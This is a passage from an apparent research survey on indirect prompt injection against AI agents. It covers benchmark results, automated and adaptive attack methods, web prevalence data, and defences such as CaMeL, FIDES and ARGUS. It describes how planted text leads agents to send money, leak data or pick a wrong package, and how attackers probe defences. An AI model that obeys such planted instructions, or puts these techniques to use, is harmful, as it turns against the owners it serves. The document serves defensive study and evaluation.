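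In April 2025 results from Evtimov and colleagues, attacks partly succeeded in 16–86% of tests, depending on the model and its defences, but completely succeeded in only 0–17%. Most of the attacker's goals took several steps, and the agents often clicked the wrong thing or returned to the user's task. Even without an attack, they completed only 2–21% of ordinary web tasks. The researchers call this "security by incompetence". OpenAI's o1, which did best on the ordinary tasks, also had the highest rate of complete success for attackers, at 16.7%. Agents have become much more capable since then, so a hijacked agent is now more likely to finish what the attacker wants.

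The attacker in these tests knew what the user had asked for. Without that knowledge, partial success fell from 50% to 32% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 23% to 7% for GPT-4o. Someone who leaves a comment in a shared world rarely knows what users will ask the agents that read it to do, so the lower figures are more realistic there.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines 97 user tasks in a simulated office with attackers' goals to make 629 tests. The attacker's text appears where a third party could have written it, such as in an email that the agent has to read. Programs measure how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal.

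AgentDojo's rule for success is strict. *Render Before Reading* (2026) points out that an attack counts as a failure if the agent tries to send money to the attacker but enters the wrong account number. The success rate can therefore leave out agents that obeyed the attacker but made a mistake. One goal, booking an expensive hotel and also emailing the user's personal data, never succeeded against GPT-4o, often because the agent did only one of the two.

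An outside author gains little from knowing the names of the user and the model. In attacks on GPT-4o, that knowledge raised the success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%.

### Results from 2026

People wrote AgentDojo's original attacks by hand. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used software to search for better ones. In the more successful of their two methods, one model writes the text, a second scores the target's response, and the first tries again. In tests published in June 2026, attacks from this method succeeded in 45.2% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 4.7% on GPT-5.

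GPT-5 wrote those attacks, which were meant to work on many different tasks. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them instead, the success rate against GPT-5 dropped to 0.4%. The success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the target, and a model that resists today's attacks may not resist those written by a better future model.

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran OpenClaw on a real virtual machine instead of in a simulation, with test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The attackers' goals included sending money from the wallet and turning off the firewall. The table shows the results from May 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest overall attack success rate, and for all five models tested.

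| Where the attacker's text was | Tests per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Range for all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 50–100% |
| File on the agent's machine | 50 | 0% | 0–50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 2–20% |
| Public tutorial page | 50 | 0% | 0–20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 10.7–29.6% |

Group chat did so badly because OpenClaw passed group members' messages to the model in the user's role, while it marked results from tools as tool output. A stranger's messages therefore carried the same authority as the owner's. Group chat accounted for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Elsewhere, the model failed three of 154 tests, or about 2%. The overall rate of 10.7% therefore depends heavily on how many group chat tests the researchers included.

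The attacker's goal can matter just as much. Most benchmarks use goals unrelated to the user's task, such as changing a password while the user sets up a payment. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tried small changes to the task itself, such as paying 51 instead of 50 or making the payment a day late. They tested six commercial models before 27 September 2026, along with Meta-SecAlign, an open model trained to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts worked. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark in which some instructions in outside text are useful, so an agent can't ignore them all.

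| Model | Unrelated goal, AgentDojo | Error in the user's task, AgentDojo | Error in the user's task, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 35.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 31.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 32.0% |

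The columns are not strictly comparable. An attack with an unrelated goal counted as successful only if it changed the simulated office, while most attacks meant to cause an error counted if the agent made the wrong tool call. But the difference was just as clear in tasks such as answering questions from a document, where the same judge assessed both kinds of attack. In those tasks, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.4% for unrelated goals and 33.0% for errors.

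The model that wrote these attacks knew the user's request and the correct next step, which a stranger in a shared world usually wouldn't. The tested models had no extra safeguards and used little or no reasoning. The rates are therefore probably higher than an ordinary outside author could achieve, but they show that a model can reject nearly every obvious diversion and still accept a wrong amount. An attack that changes an amount, like agent data injection, leaves the agent doing something close to what its owner requested.

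### Rates that developers report

When Anthropic introduced a test version of its browser extension in August 2025, it reported that 23.6% of 123 attacks on the browser agent worked without safeguards (Willison, 2025). Anthropic later tested improved safeguards against an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. By late 2025, the success rate was 1%, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

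The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate against Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. The figure was 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. In June 2026, Anthropic had described Mythos 5's result as the best so far on a Gray Swan benchmark.

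No successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it doesn't prove the true rate is zero. If each scenario was one independent attempt, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about 5% of the time. Gong and colleagues got Opus 5 to make errors at a higher rate than 2.3%, using subtler goals and no safeguards around the model.

It is difficult to compare companies using their own reports. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared the disclosures of three leading developers and found that Anthropic was the only one to publish either success rates for 1 to 200 attempts or results with safeguards on and off. Outside tests, such as those by Gong and colleagues, at least put every model through the same attacks.

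### Why a low rate can still matter

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success. A hundred attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and 300 give about 95%.

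Real attempts are rarely independent. Hofer and colleagues used two versions of their search against GPT-5. One produced separate texts for each pair of user task and attacker's goal, and the other produced texts meant to work on any pair. Their average success rates were 4.5% and 4.7%. The researchers tested each pair with four texts, running each text six times. If those 24 attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, about two thirds of the pairs would have had at least one success. The actual shares were about 14% for the separate texts and 30% for the general ones.

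The separate texts worked fairly reliably on a few pairs and almost never on the rest. Repeating an attack does little to improve its chances when the agent always resists it, so the formula can greatly overstate the danger from repeated attempts. It can also understate it if the attacker learns from each failure, like the researcher who reworded his rule using Ash's reasons for refusing.

In a shared world, many agents can read the same text. If 10,000 agents read a comment and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the comment will hijack 100 agents on average. That average holds even if the agents' responses are correlated, but the actual number could then be far from 100. If all the agents run on the same model and do similar tasks, nearly all of them may resist or nearly all may obey.

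Each owner in this example faces only a 1% risk from the comment. But the attacker has to write it only once, and can test drafts on a private agent first, as Zenity Labs did before its campaign on Moltbook. A platform's operator therefore has reason to worry about a rate that an individual owner might ignore.

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence is to put markers around text from outside and tell the model not to follow instructions between them. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting. This needs no training and costs little to run. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested several defences on GPT-4o in 2024, many of them helped the agent complete more ordinary tasks, probably because they put more emphasis on the user's request. Under attack, however, agents with any of the defences completed 15–20% fewer of their tasks.

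How much a warning in the system prompt helps depends on the model. In WASP, a warning about instructions on web pages cut the rate of partially successful attacks from 32% to 17% for GPT-4o when it read pages as text, but only from 58% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

An outside author can imitate ordinary markers, as the *ChatInject* attacks did. Two newer methods that Gong and colleagues describe avoid this by recording each token's source in the numbers the model computes with, where an outside author cannot type it. Instructional Segment Embedding adds this signal at the model's input, and Augmented Intermediate Representations adds it at every layer. The developer still has to train the model to use the signal, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a text's style may compete with it.

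### Training models to resist

Developers also train models to respect the order of priority that the tags set, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. This training did not stop attacks from diverting the models in WASP. GPT-4o-mini and o1 received web pages only as tool results, the lowest rank, yet attacks partly succeeded in 54% of tests on GPT-4o-mini and 58–86% on o1. The rate for GPT-4o-mini was lower, at 35%, in other software that didn't use the ranking. But the two programs also differed in other ways, including how much of the agent's history they kept in the context, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Both models are also long out of date.

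Other methods fine-tune a model to resist prompt injection. SecAlign, for example, gives the model a text with a planted instruction and trains it to prefer an answer that ignores the instruction over one that follows it. Meta-SecAlign, the open model in the table above, was trained this way.

On tasks such as summarising a document, Meta-SecAlign followed at least one of three unrelated instructions in 3.2% of cases. The rate rose to 36.7% when the instructions asked for an error in the answer, and to 18.4% when they asked for something harmful but related to the task. The model had apparently learned to reject instructions unrelated to its task more than to check who wrote them. LocalAlign, a remedy proposed by the same researchers, adds examples of these subtler attacks to the training.

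Training can also go too far and make a model ignore every instruction in outside text. Such a model can't install a program by following its manual or apply a fix that a project's maintainer recommends. It would still score well on a benchmark with only hostile instructions, so AgentDyn includes useful ones to catch this fault.

### Filtering what the model reads

A filter checks outside text before the model sees it. Some filters stop the agent when they find a suspected attack, while others, such as DataFilter, delete the suspected instructions and pass on the rest. Deleting a harmless sentence by mistake usually does less damage than stopping the whole task, unless the agent needed that sentence.

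Debenedetti and colleagues tested a filter that stopped the agent when it detected an attack. It cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Another defence cut the rate to 7.5% by having the model choose which tools it needed before it read any outside text. For example, an agent asked only to summarise some emails had no tool for sending email. This defence fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. It also fails when the attack needs only the tools that the user's task requires, as it did in 17% of the tests.

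Filters that look for suspicious wording also tend to miss attacks that contain none, such as Shah's log entries and the forged records of Choi and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues combined a filter for known text patterns with a second check that then allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person for approval. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this stopped all the attacks in their benchmark, which had succeeded in 27.2% of tests without it. On ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls. But they had written seven of its rules for the resources that their own attacks targeted, such as the wallet. They tested the defence with only one model and don't claim that it would protect agents in general.

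### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that strong adaptive attacks could bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. As the title suggests, a defender has to commit to a method first, and an attacker can then study it and look for what it misses.

Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. They designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks, but many studies still report results only on its original ones. A defence that stops 99% of a fixed set of attacks may still do badly against an attacker who has read about the defence.

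Since then, researchers have developed better ways to search for such attacks. AutoInject, from February 2026, trains a model to write attacks by rewarding it when they succeed. AutoDojo, from June, repeatedly revises attacks based on how the target responds. Developers can also use tools like these to find weaknesses before attackers do, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

SecOPD, a training method from August 2026, is designed to resist adaptive attacks. According to Gong and colleagues, it uses two copies of a model. The teacher stays unchanged and receives only the clean text. The student receives the same text with a planted instruction, and training moves its answers towards the teacher's. This gives the student a correct answer to learn from even when the attack is subtle. LocalAlign also addresses a weakness that earlier training had left open. Attackers can study both methods, so only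 new adaptive tests can show how long their protection lasts.

### How common planted instructions are on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news about the subject. It found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million. Even the lowest rate reported for Moltbook, 0.35% of posts, is several hundred times higher, though the two studies searched in different ways.

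Website operators had written most of these instructions themselves. Only 1.8% came from user contributions such as comments, and another 17.6% were in content that third parties had supplied, such as job postings. Roughly a fifth therefore came from outside authors, the group that matters for shared worlds.

The researchers found more examples through two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. They sorted these by purpose, and some examples had more than one.

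| Purpose | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Redirecting the model for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting products, people or websites | 1,521 | 10% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

Many authors were trying to protect their sites from AI companies' data collection. There were only 13 attempts at data theft, which is very few given how much attention researchers give to such attacks. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the text, and about 87% of the text was invisible to human visitors.

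The researchers tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models, placing each instruction in four versions of the page and asking the models for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). Small models did so most often, in 8% of trials with plain text, while commercial models did so in 0.6% of trials overall.

Across all models, attacks succeeded in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% with HTML. The HTML includes the code that hides an instruction from human visitors. Converting a page to plain text removes this clue, much as careless serialisation removes the boundary between a name and a message. However, 20% of the HTML trials ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long for the model. In six trials, a model warned about the planted instruction but followed it anyway.

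These tests measured only summaries, so they don't show how often an agent with tools would have done something harmful. The count is also a minimum, because a search for known English phrases misses unusual wording, other languages and false claims that contain no instructions. The web archive also has little content from behind a login, such as social media feeds and much of the text in shared worlds.

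Many of the instructions had been online for a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained one then. The number of instructions may also be rising, since Google reported 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

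## Tracking who wrote what and limiting what it can influence

Training and filters make a model less likely to obey a stranger's text, but the model still decides what to do with it. Information-flow control gives part of that decision to ordinary software. The software labels each piece of text with who could have written it, copies the label to anything made from that text, and checks the label before the agent acts. Even if the model follows a planted instruction, the check can stop the resulting payment or email.

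### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics of such labels in 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft applied it to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), using two kinds of label. An integrity label records who may have influenced a value, and therefore which actions the value may influence. A confidentiality label records who may see the value. For example, a stranger's email has low integrity but may contain nothing secret, while a company's payroll file has high integrity but is confidential.

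In the simplest scheme, text is either trusted or untrusted, and a result is only as trusted as its least trusted input. A more detailed scheme lists people. Let W(x) be the people who could have written x, and R(x) the people allowed to read it. For a result z made from x and y:

- W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y)
- R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

When an agent combines sources, anyone who wrote one of them could have influenced the result, and only people allowed to read all of them may read it. Suppose Ana's agent summarises a memo and an email. Ana wrote the memo, which she and Ben may read. Carl, a customer, wrote the email, which only he and Ana may read. Ana and Carl could both have influenced the summary, and only Ana may read it. Adding more sources can add possible writers and remove permitted readers, but never the reverse.

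Language models make it harder to carry labels precisely from input to output, because software can't easily tell which passages in the context shaped the model's answer. Costa and colleagues therefore give the answer the combined label of everything the model read. Once the context contains one stranger's comment, everything the model writes from that context counts as untrusted.

Before each tool call, the software can apply two rules:

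- **Integrity:** an action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the choice of action and all its details are trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** the agent may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

The confidentiality rule limits what an attacker can gain from prompt injection, but doesn't prevent it. A stranger might still get the agent to send a message, but the message couldn't contain anything its recipients weren't allowed to read.

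The rules protect only the actions they cover. Costa and colleagues treat the agent's answer to its owner as harmless and check only tool calls. The EchoLeak attack stole data through an image in such an answer, so an assistant like Copilot would need to check its answers too, which the design allows.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on an older proposal by Simon Willison to use two models, a privileged one that can call tools but never sees outside text, and a quarantined one that reads outside text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the new system handles a request to find Bob's address in the owner's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

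1. The privileged model reads only the owner's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable that the privileged model can't see.
3. The quarantined model extracts Bob's address from the email. Its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address is as untrusted as the email.
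5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy. It sends the message if the address is one the owner already trusts, and otherwise it can ask the owner.

Willison's original proposal had no equivalent of the last two steps, so an attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address.

CaMeL therefore guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the program, though it can influence which existing branches run. It also guarantees that the interpreter blocks any tool call that breaks the policy, even if an attacker has manipulated both models. Both guarantees require a correct interpreter and a suitable policy. Choi and colleagues found a bug that dropped labels, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports further weaknesses in CaMeL's defences and presents a design that avoids them with a formally verified interpreter.

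Unlike the normal mode, the strict mode also covers indirect influence. Suppose the program pays a fixed sum to a fixed account if an email contains the word "urgent". Nothing from the email appears in the payment, but the email's sender decides whether the payment happens, so the strict mode counts it as influenced by the email.

Agents complete many fewer tasks with this protection, as the tests by Choi and colleagues showed. *ATrust* (2026) tested CaMeL with an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on AgentDojo. Attacks never succeeded in three of the four environments and succeeded in 0.7% of attempts in the fourth, travel booking. Under attack, the agent completed 37.0% of its tasks with CaMeL and 61.5% without it. In travel booking, it completed 5.0% with CaMeL and 50.7% without it. CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent,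 according to its developers' figures, cited in *Kairos* (2026).

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, which are Python functions that allow or deny individual tool calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises them for judging each call separately, which makes it hard to express a rule about a sequence of calls, such as a limit on repeated payments. If the owner often has to approve calls, they may start approving everything. Willison says he finds security policies hard to think through, even after two decades of working on application security.

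### FIDES: hiding untrusted values from the planner

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan without seeing what the tools return. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, lets its planning model see each result and choose the next step, but hides the parts that would make the context untrusted. For example, the planner might see an email's date and identifier, with variable names in place of its subject and body.

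The planner can pass a hidden value to a tool without reading it. If the owner asks it to forward three emails to a colleague, it doesn't need to see their text. It can also have a quarantined model summarise them and then forward the summary unread. In both cases, the owner decides to send the message and chooses the recipient. The policy can require this while still allowing untrusted text in the message's body.

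Some tasks require a decision based on the hidden text. Suppose the owner tells the agent to check the emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The planner has the quarantined model check whether any email contains a request and limits its output to "yes" or "no". The planner reads that output and, if it is "yes", has the quarantined model fill in the event's details, which stay hidden.

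The answer is still untrusted, since a stranger's email could have changed it. But a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, so it can't contain an instruction. FIDES can record the type of an answer in its label, which lets a policy accept a single bit where it would reject a sentence. The stranger could still get a false meeting added to the calendar.

The planner may also open a variable and read the full text. The context then becomes untrusted, and the rules block consequential actions from that point on.

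Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when there was no attack. The middle row is for an agent that tracks labels and obeys the rules but can't hide anything from its planner.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
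| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The averages across the four environments are 84%, 42% and 50%, so hiding untrusted values recovered some of the tasks that the rules had blocked, but far from all. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With the rules on, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers checked them by hand and judged that none was a real success. Their reasons for discounting such cases included that the policy permitted the action, or that the attack changed only some text and not what the agent did. Zero successes therefore means that no attack broke the rules, though the owner may still have received a false summary.

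The test was also favourable because the labels for untrusted fields matched the attacks exactly. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, whereas a company would have to work out for itself which fields an outsider can write to. The tested version also left out the restricted answers, such as "yes" or "no", because few of AgentDojo's tasks needed them.

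FIDES prevents the agent from copying secret data to someone who isn't allowed to read it, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still be able to infer part of what it read. The extra calls to the quarantined model also take time and tokens. Costa and colleagues haven't optimised the system and give no overall figure for this overhead.

### ARGUS: checking the grounds for each action

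An agent can't carry out some requests without following outside text. If its owner asks it to pay the latest electricity bill, the amount and account have to come from the bill. In *ARGUS*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) try to separate legitimate evidence in such a text from an attacker's additions. In their example, someone has added a note to the bill asking for a second payment, to a different account, as a service charge.

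ARGUS starts by extracting limits from the owner's request, such as the kind of task and what the owner has authorised. As the agent works, ARGUS builds a graph that links each text to the action that fetched it, and each action to the texts the model had read. A model divides every new text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. It labels the note about the service charge anomalous because nothing earlier in the graph supports the charge.

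When the agent proposes an action that would change something, another check traces each detail, such as the account number, back to the passages that support it. If any of those passages are anomalous, ARGUS tests whether the benign ones alone would justify the same action. It also tests the action against the limits from the owner's request. If the action fails either test, ARGUS blocks it and gives the agent a hint, such as to verify the payee and try again.

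The anomalous passages stay in the context, because deleting them made the agent worse at its tasks. They just can't justify an action.

Weng and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentLure, from 40 tasks that depend on outside text, each with eight kinds of attack. They used GPT-4o-mini for both the agent and the checks. ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. It used 1.24 times as many tokens. Labelling passages was the most important step, since the attack success rate was 25.0% without it.

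ARGUS does not guarantee protection, because its checks rely on models that an attacker can also try to deceive. To test this, the researchers gave the four people who had written the attacks a full description of ARGUS and a record of how it had blocked them. Their rewritten attacks succeeded in 5.9% of attempts. ARGUS was weakest against attacks in messages passed between agents, where the success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.0%. The researchers tried each rewritten attack only once, so an automated search that learns from many failures might do better.

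In one failure, ARGUS allowed a payment on an invoice that the attacker had forged entirely. The evidence contained only the attacker's version of events, and every step from the owner's request to the payment was consistent. Better checking wouldn't remove this limit, because the system would need information about whether the invoice came from the real supplier.

The table compares the three systems. The tests used different models and attacks, so the rates are only a rough guide.

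| System and model | What it guarantees | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, strict mode, GPT-5.2 | Outside text can't add steps, and no tool call breaks the policy | 0%, down from 49.1% | 36.5%, down from 86.5% | About 2.8 times in its developers' tests |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Untrusted text the planner reads can't lead to a restricted action | 0% after a manual check | 50%, down from 84% | No figure |
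| ARGUS, GPT-4o-mini | Nothing, because models make the judgements | 3.8%, down from 28.8% | 87.5%, down from 92.5% | 1.24 times |

### Buying a sword with labelled fields

In the imaginary game market, a player asks an agent to buy a cheap sword for at most 50 coins. A listing named "Cheapest Sword in Town" costs 40 coins, and another sword costs 12. The agent's software could label the values as follows.

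| Value | Who determines it | Label | What it may influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and limit | The owner | Trusted | Whether to buy, what kind of item, and the most to pay |
| Item name | The seller | Untrusted | Nothing, though the agent may show it to the owner |
| Price | The seller sets it and the server enforces it | Trusted as the amount the buyer will pay | Which sword to buy |
| Payee | The server, from the seller's account | Trusted as the account for this listing | Where the money goes |

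A list of possible writers isn't enough, as the price shows. The seller chose the number, so a rule that rejected everything a seller had influenced would reject every price in the market. The policy has to make an exception for prices because the server charges exactly what the listing shows. The exception lets the agent trust that it will be charged 40 coins, but not that the sword is worth that much.

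With these labels, the agent's program can select the items that the server classes as swords, find the lowest price and buy that listing for 12 coins. The policy allows the purchase because it depends only on the owner's request and the server's fields, not on the name "Cheapest Sword in Town".

If the model reads the item names and then picks the sword for 40 coins, its choice inherits the untrusted label, so the policy blocks the purchase. The policy also blocks payment to an account number a seller wrote in an item's name, because the payee has to come from the server's field.

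This works because the owner asked for something the server can measure. If the owner wants a sword that looks good with green armour, the sellers' descriptions may be the only useful information, and the strict policy would block the purchase. A looser policy could let descriptions influence the choice while still protecting the price limit and the payee. The owner would lose at most 50 coins, but a seller's false description could again determine which sword the agent buys.

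### Several authors and labels that spread

If a shared document has one label for the whole text, that label has to include everyone who can edit it, which on a public wiki is almost anyone. Similarly, one outsider's comment makes a company's entire planning document untrusted unless the software labels the comment separately.

FIDES can label each field of a tool's result, so an email's sender and body can have different labels, which helps against data injection. Finer labels for ordinary documents would require a platform to record who wrote each paragraph and pass this on to the agent. The record also has to stay current. An agent named Ash approved a rulebook that an outsider kept editing, so a label from the day of approval would have become wrong.

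A summary inherits the labels of all its sources, even those that contributed nothing. Costa and colleagues describe a remedy by Siddiqui and others, which looks for a smaller set of sources that leads to a similar answer. The model then writes a new answer from those sources alone, and the new answer gets only their labels. This helps when the untrusted text was irrelevant, but not when the owner wanted that text summarized, as with customers' complaints.

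Labels can spread until the agent can do almost nothing. In the AgentDojo tests, the ordinary agent's completion rate in Slack fell from 93.3% to 20.0% once it had to obey the rules. A small mistake by the planner can have the same effect. In one task, the owner had named the Slack channel to use, but GPT-4o listed all the channels anyway, which brought untrusted text into the context and unnecessarily lowered the context's label.

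An agent can also satisfy the rules by acting without reading untrusted text. One banking task asked the agent to change the owner's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The subject was hidden, so the agent judged the transaction by its large amount alone and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the agent had read only trusted fields. The labels kept strangers' text from influencing the decision, but they couldn't ensure that the agent had enough information to make it.

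Someone also has to decide whom to trust. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that CaMeL expects users to say which tools or agents they trust, and calls this a strong assumption. For example, the owner of a shopping agent may never have heard of most of the sellers the agent reads about.

### When other people give the instructions

If outside text must never lead to an action, an agent can't follow someone else's written instructions, even when its owner wants it to. Many banking tasks failed under FIDES for this reason. The owner asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file made the context untrusted, so the rules blocked the payment. Costa and colleagues count this as the intended behaviour, though the owner would still have to make the payment by hand.

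*The LLMbda Calculus* reaches a similar conclusion from tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Some kinds of task required weaker defences, but the paper's design makes the developer state each exception, so someone can at least review it. For example, an owner could let a landlord's message change the amount of the rent but not the account that receives it.

ARGUS handles such requests more flexibly because it assesses each passage in context. In one test, it let a landlord's notice determine an update the owner had asked for. But it relies on models' judgements, which can vary, while a fixed exception for the landlord would work the same way every time.

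Knowing who wrote a message is sometimes enough to decide whether an agent should use it. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to find a password reset link in the owner's mailbox, and FIDES failed because it couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest a planner that uses the labels to return only links from trusted addresses.

### False claims that break no rule

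A stranger can also mislead an agent with a false statement that the agent has good reason to consider. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgement manipulation. The agent has to read the text to make its decision, and the text distorts that decision even though the agent doesn't mistake it for a command.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested this with agents that add a software package to a project. Each agent chose between two packages based on the publishers' descriptions and facts supplied by the server, such as the date of the last release. The attacker, one of the two publishers, falsely described the competing package as abandoned. They used a genuine account, gave no instruction, and wrote only in their own package's description.

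The researchers made 72 such pairs and tested them on two models. Without a defence, 131 of the 144 attacks worked. They then tested several defences on those 131 attacks and on 348 honest choices between real packages. CaMeL has no ready-made policy for a package registry, so the researchers wrote three policies.

| Defence | Attacks stopped, out of 131 | Honest choices changed or refused, out of 348 |
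|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, strict policy | 131 | 348 |
| CaMeL, either of two looser policies | 0 | 0 |
| AttriGuard, which measures how outside text affects a decision | 7 | 24 |
| Removing all descriptions | 131 | 40 |
| Checking who may make each claim | 130 | 0 |

CaMeL gets these results because the owner asks for a suitable package without naming one, so the name has to come from the registry. The strict policy rejects any name from the registry and therefore refuses every choice. One of the looser policies trusts a package's name if it comes from the package's own publisher. The attacker's package also meets that condition, so correctly labeling who wrote the name doesn't exclude it.

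Telling the model who wrote each description didn't help either. The researchers presented the descriptions as statements by their publishers, and the attack still worked in all 72 tests on one model. The agent repeated that a publisher had made the claim, then relied on it. Adding a warning that nobody had checked the descriptions reduced the successes to 51. A note next to the false sentence, telling the model not to base its choice on that sentence, reduced them to three. In those three cases, the agent mistook the note for an official warning about the honest package.

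Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher has "standing" to make a claim. Let s be the publisher, u the package that the claim is about, and p the kind of claim. The rule is:

the claim is admissible if s = u, or if s ∈ authority(p)

Here authority(p) is the set of parties that the platform allows to make that kind of claim about anyone. A publisher may describe its own package, and the registry may declare any package abandoned, but a publisher may not declare a competitor's package abandoned. The platform can apply this rule without checking whether the claim is true. A model first extracts the claim from the description, though it can make mistakes. If the rule doesn't allow the claim, the software removes the sentence containing it before the agent chooses a package.

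The researchers wrote the attacks to contain the kind of claim the check is designed to detect, so the check's success against them is less informative than two other tests. In 645 comparisons between real products, the check flagged six honest descriptions (0.9%). An attacker who knew about the check produced many descriptions that passed it, but they changed only 1.7% of the agents' decisions because the claims had become too vague to persuade.

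The check allows false claims about a publisher's own product. It also misses text that suggests a new criterion for choosing, such as favouring packages with a certain feature. "Cheapest Sword in Town" might also pass, because it makes a claim about every other sword in the market without naming one.

A better model doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a version of the test where the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43 of 72 cases. The attacks were much weaker when the claim contradicted a number the agent could see. In a test where the agent had to choose among product listings by star rating, false claims changed at most 6.8% of decisions.

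### Labels lost between agents and in memory

When one agent passes text to another, the labels have to go with it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without extra policies. The owner asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The applicants' database contained a planted instruction to send a copy to an outside address.

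The team leaked the data even though every agent followed its own rules. The agent that read the database ignored the planted instruction, and so did the coordinating agent. But the coordinator put the summary into a written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request, including the instruction, as its owner's words and added an email to the outside address.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planner reads only the instructions, and the data keeps its labels. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of attempts without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Separate protection therefore stopped almost all of the benchmark's attacks, and the leak in the demonstration was an exception that an attacker would have to cause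 deliberately. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

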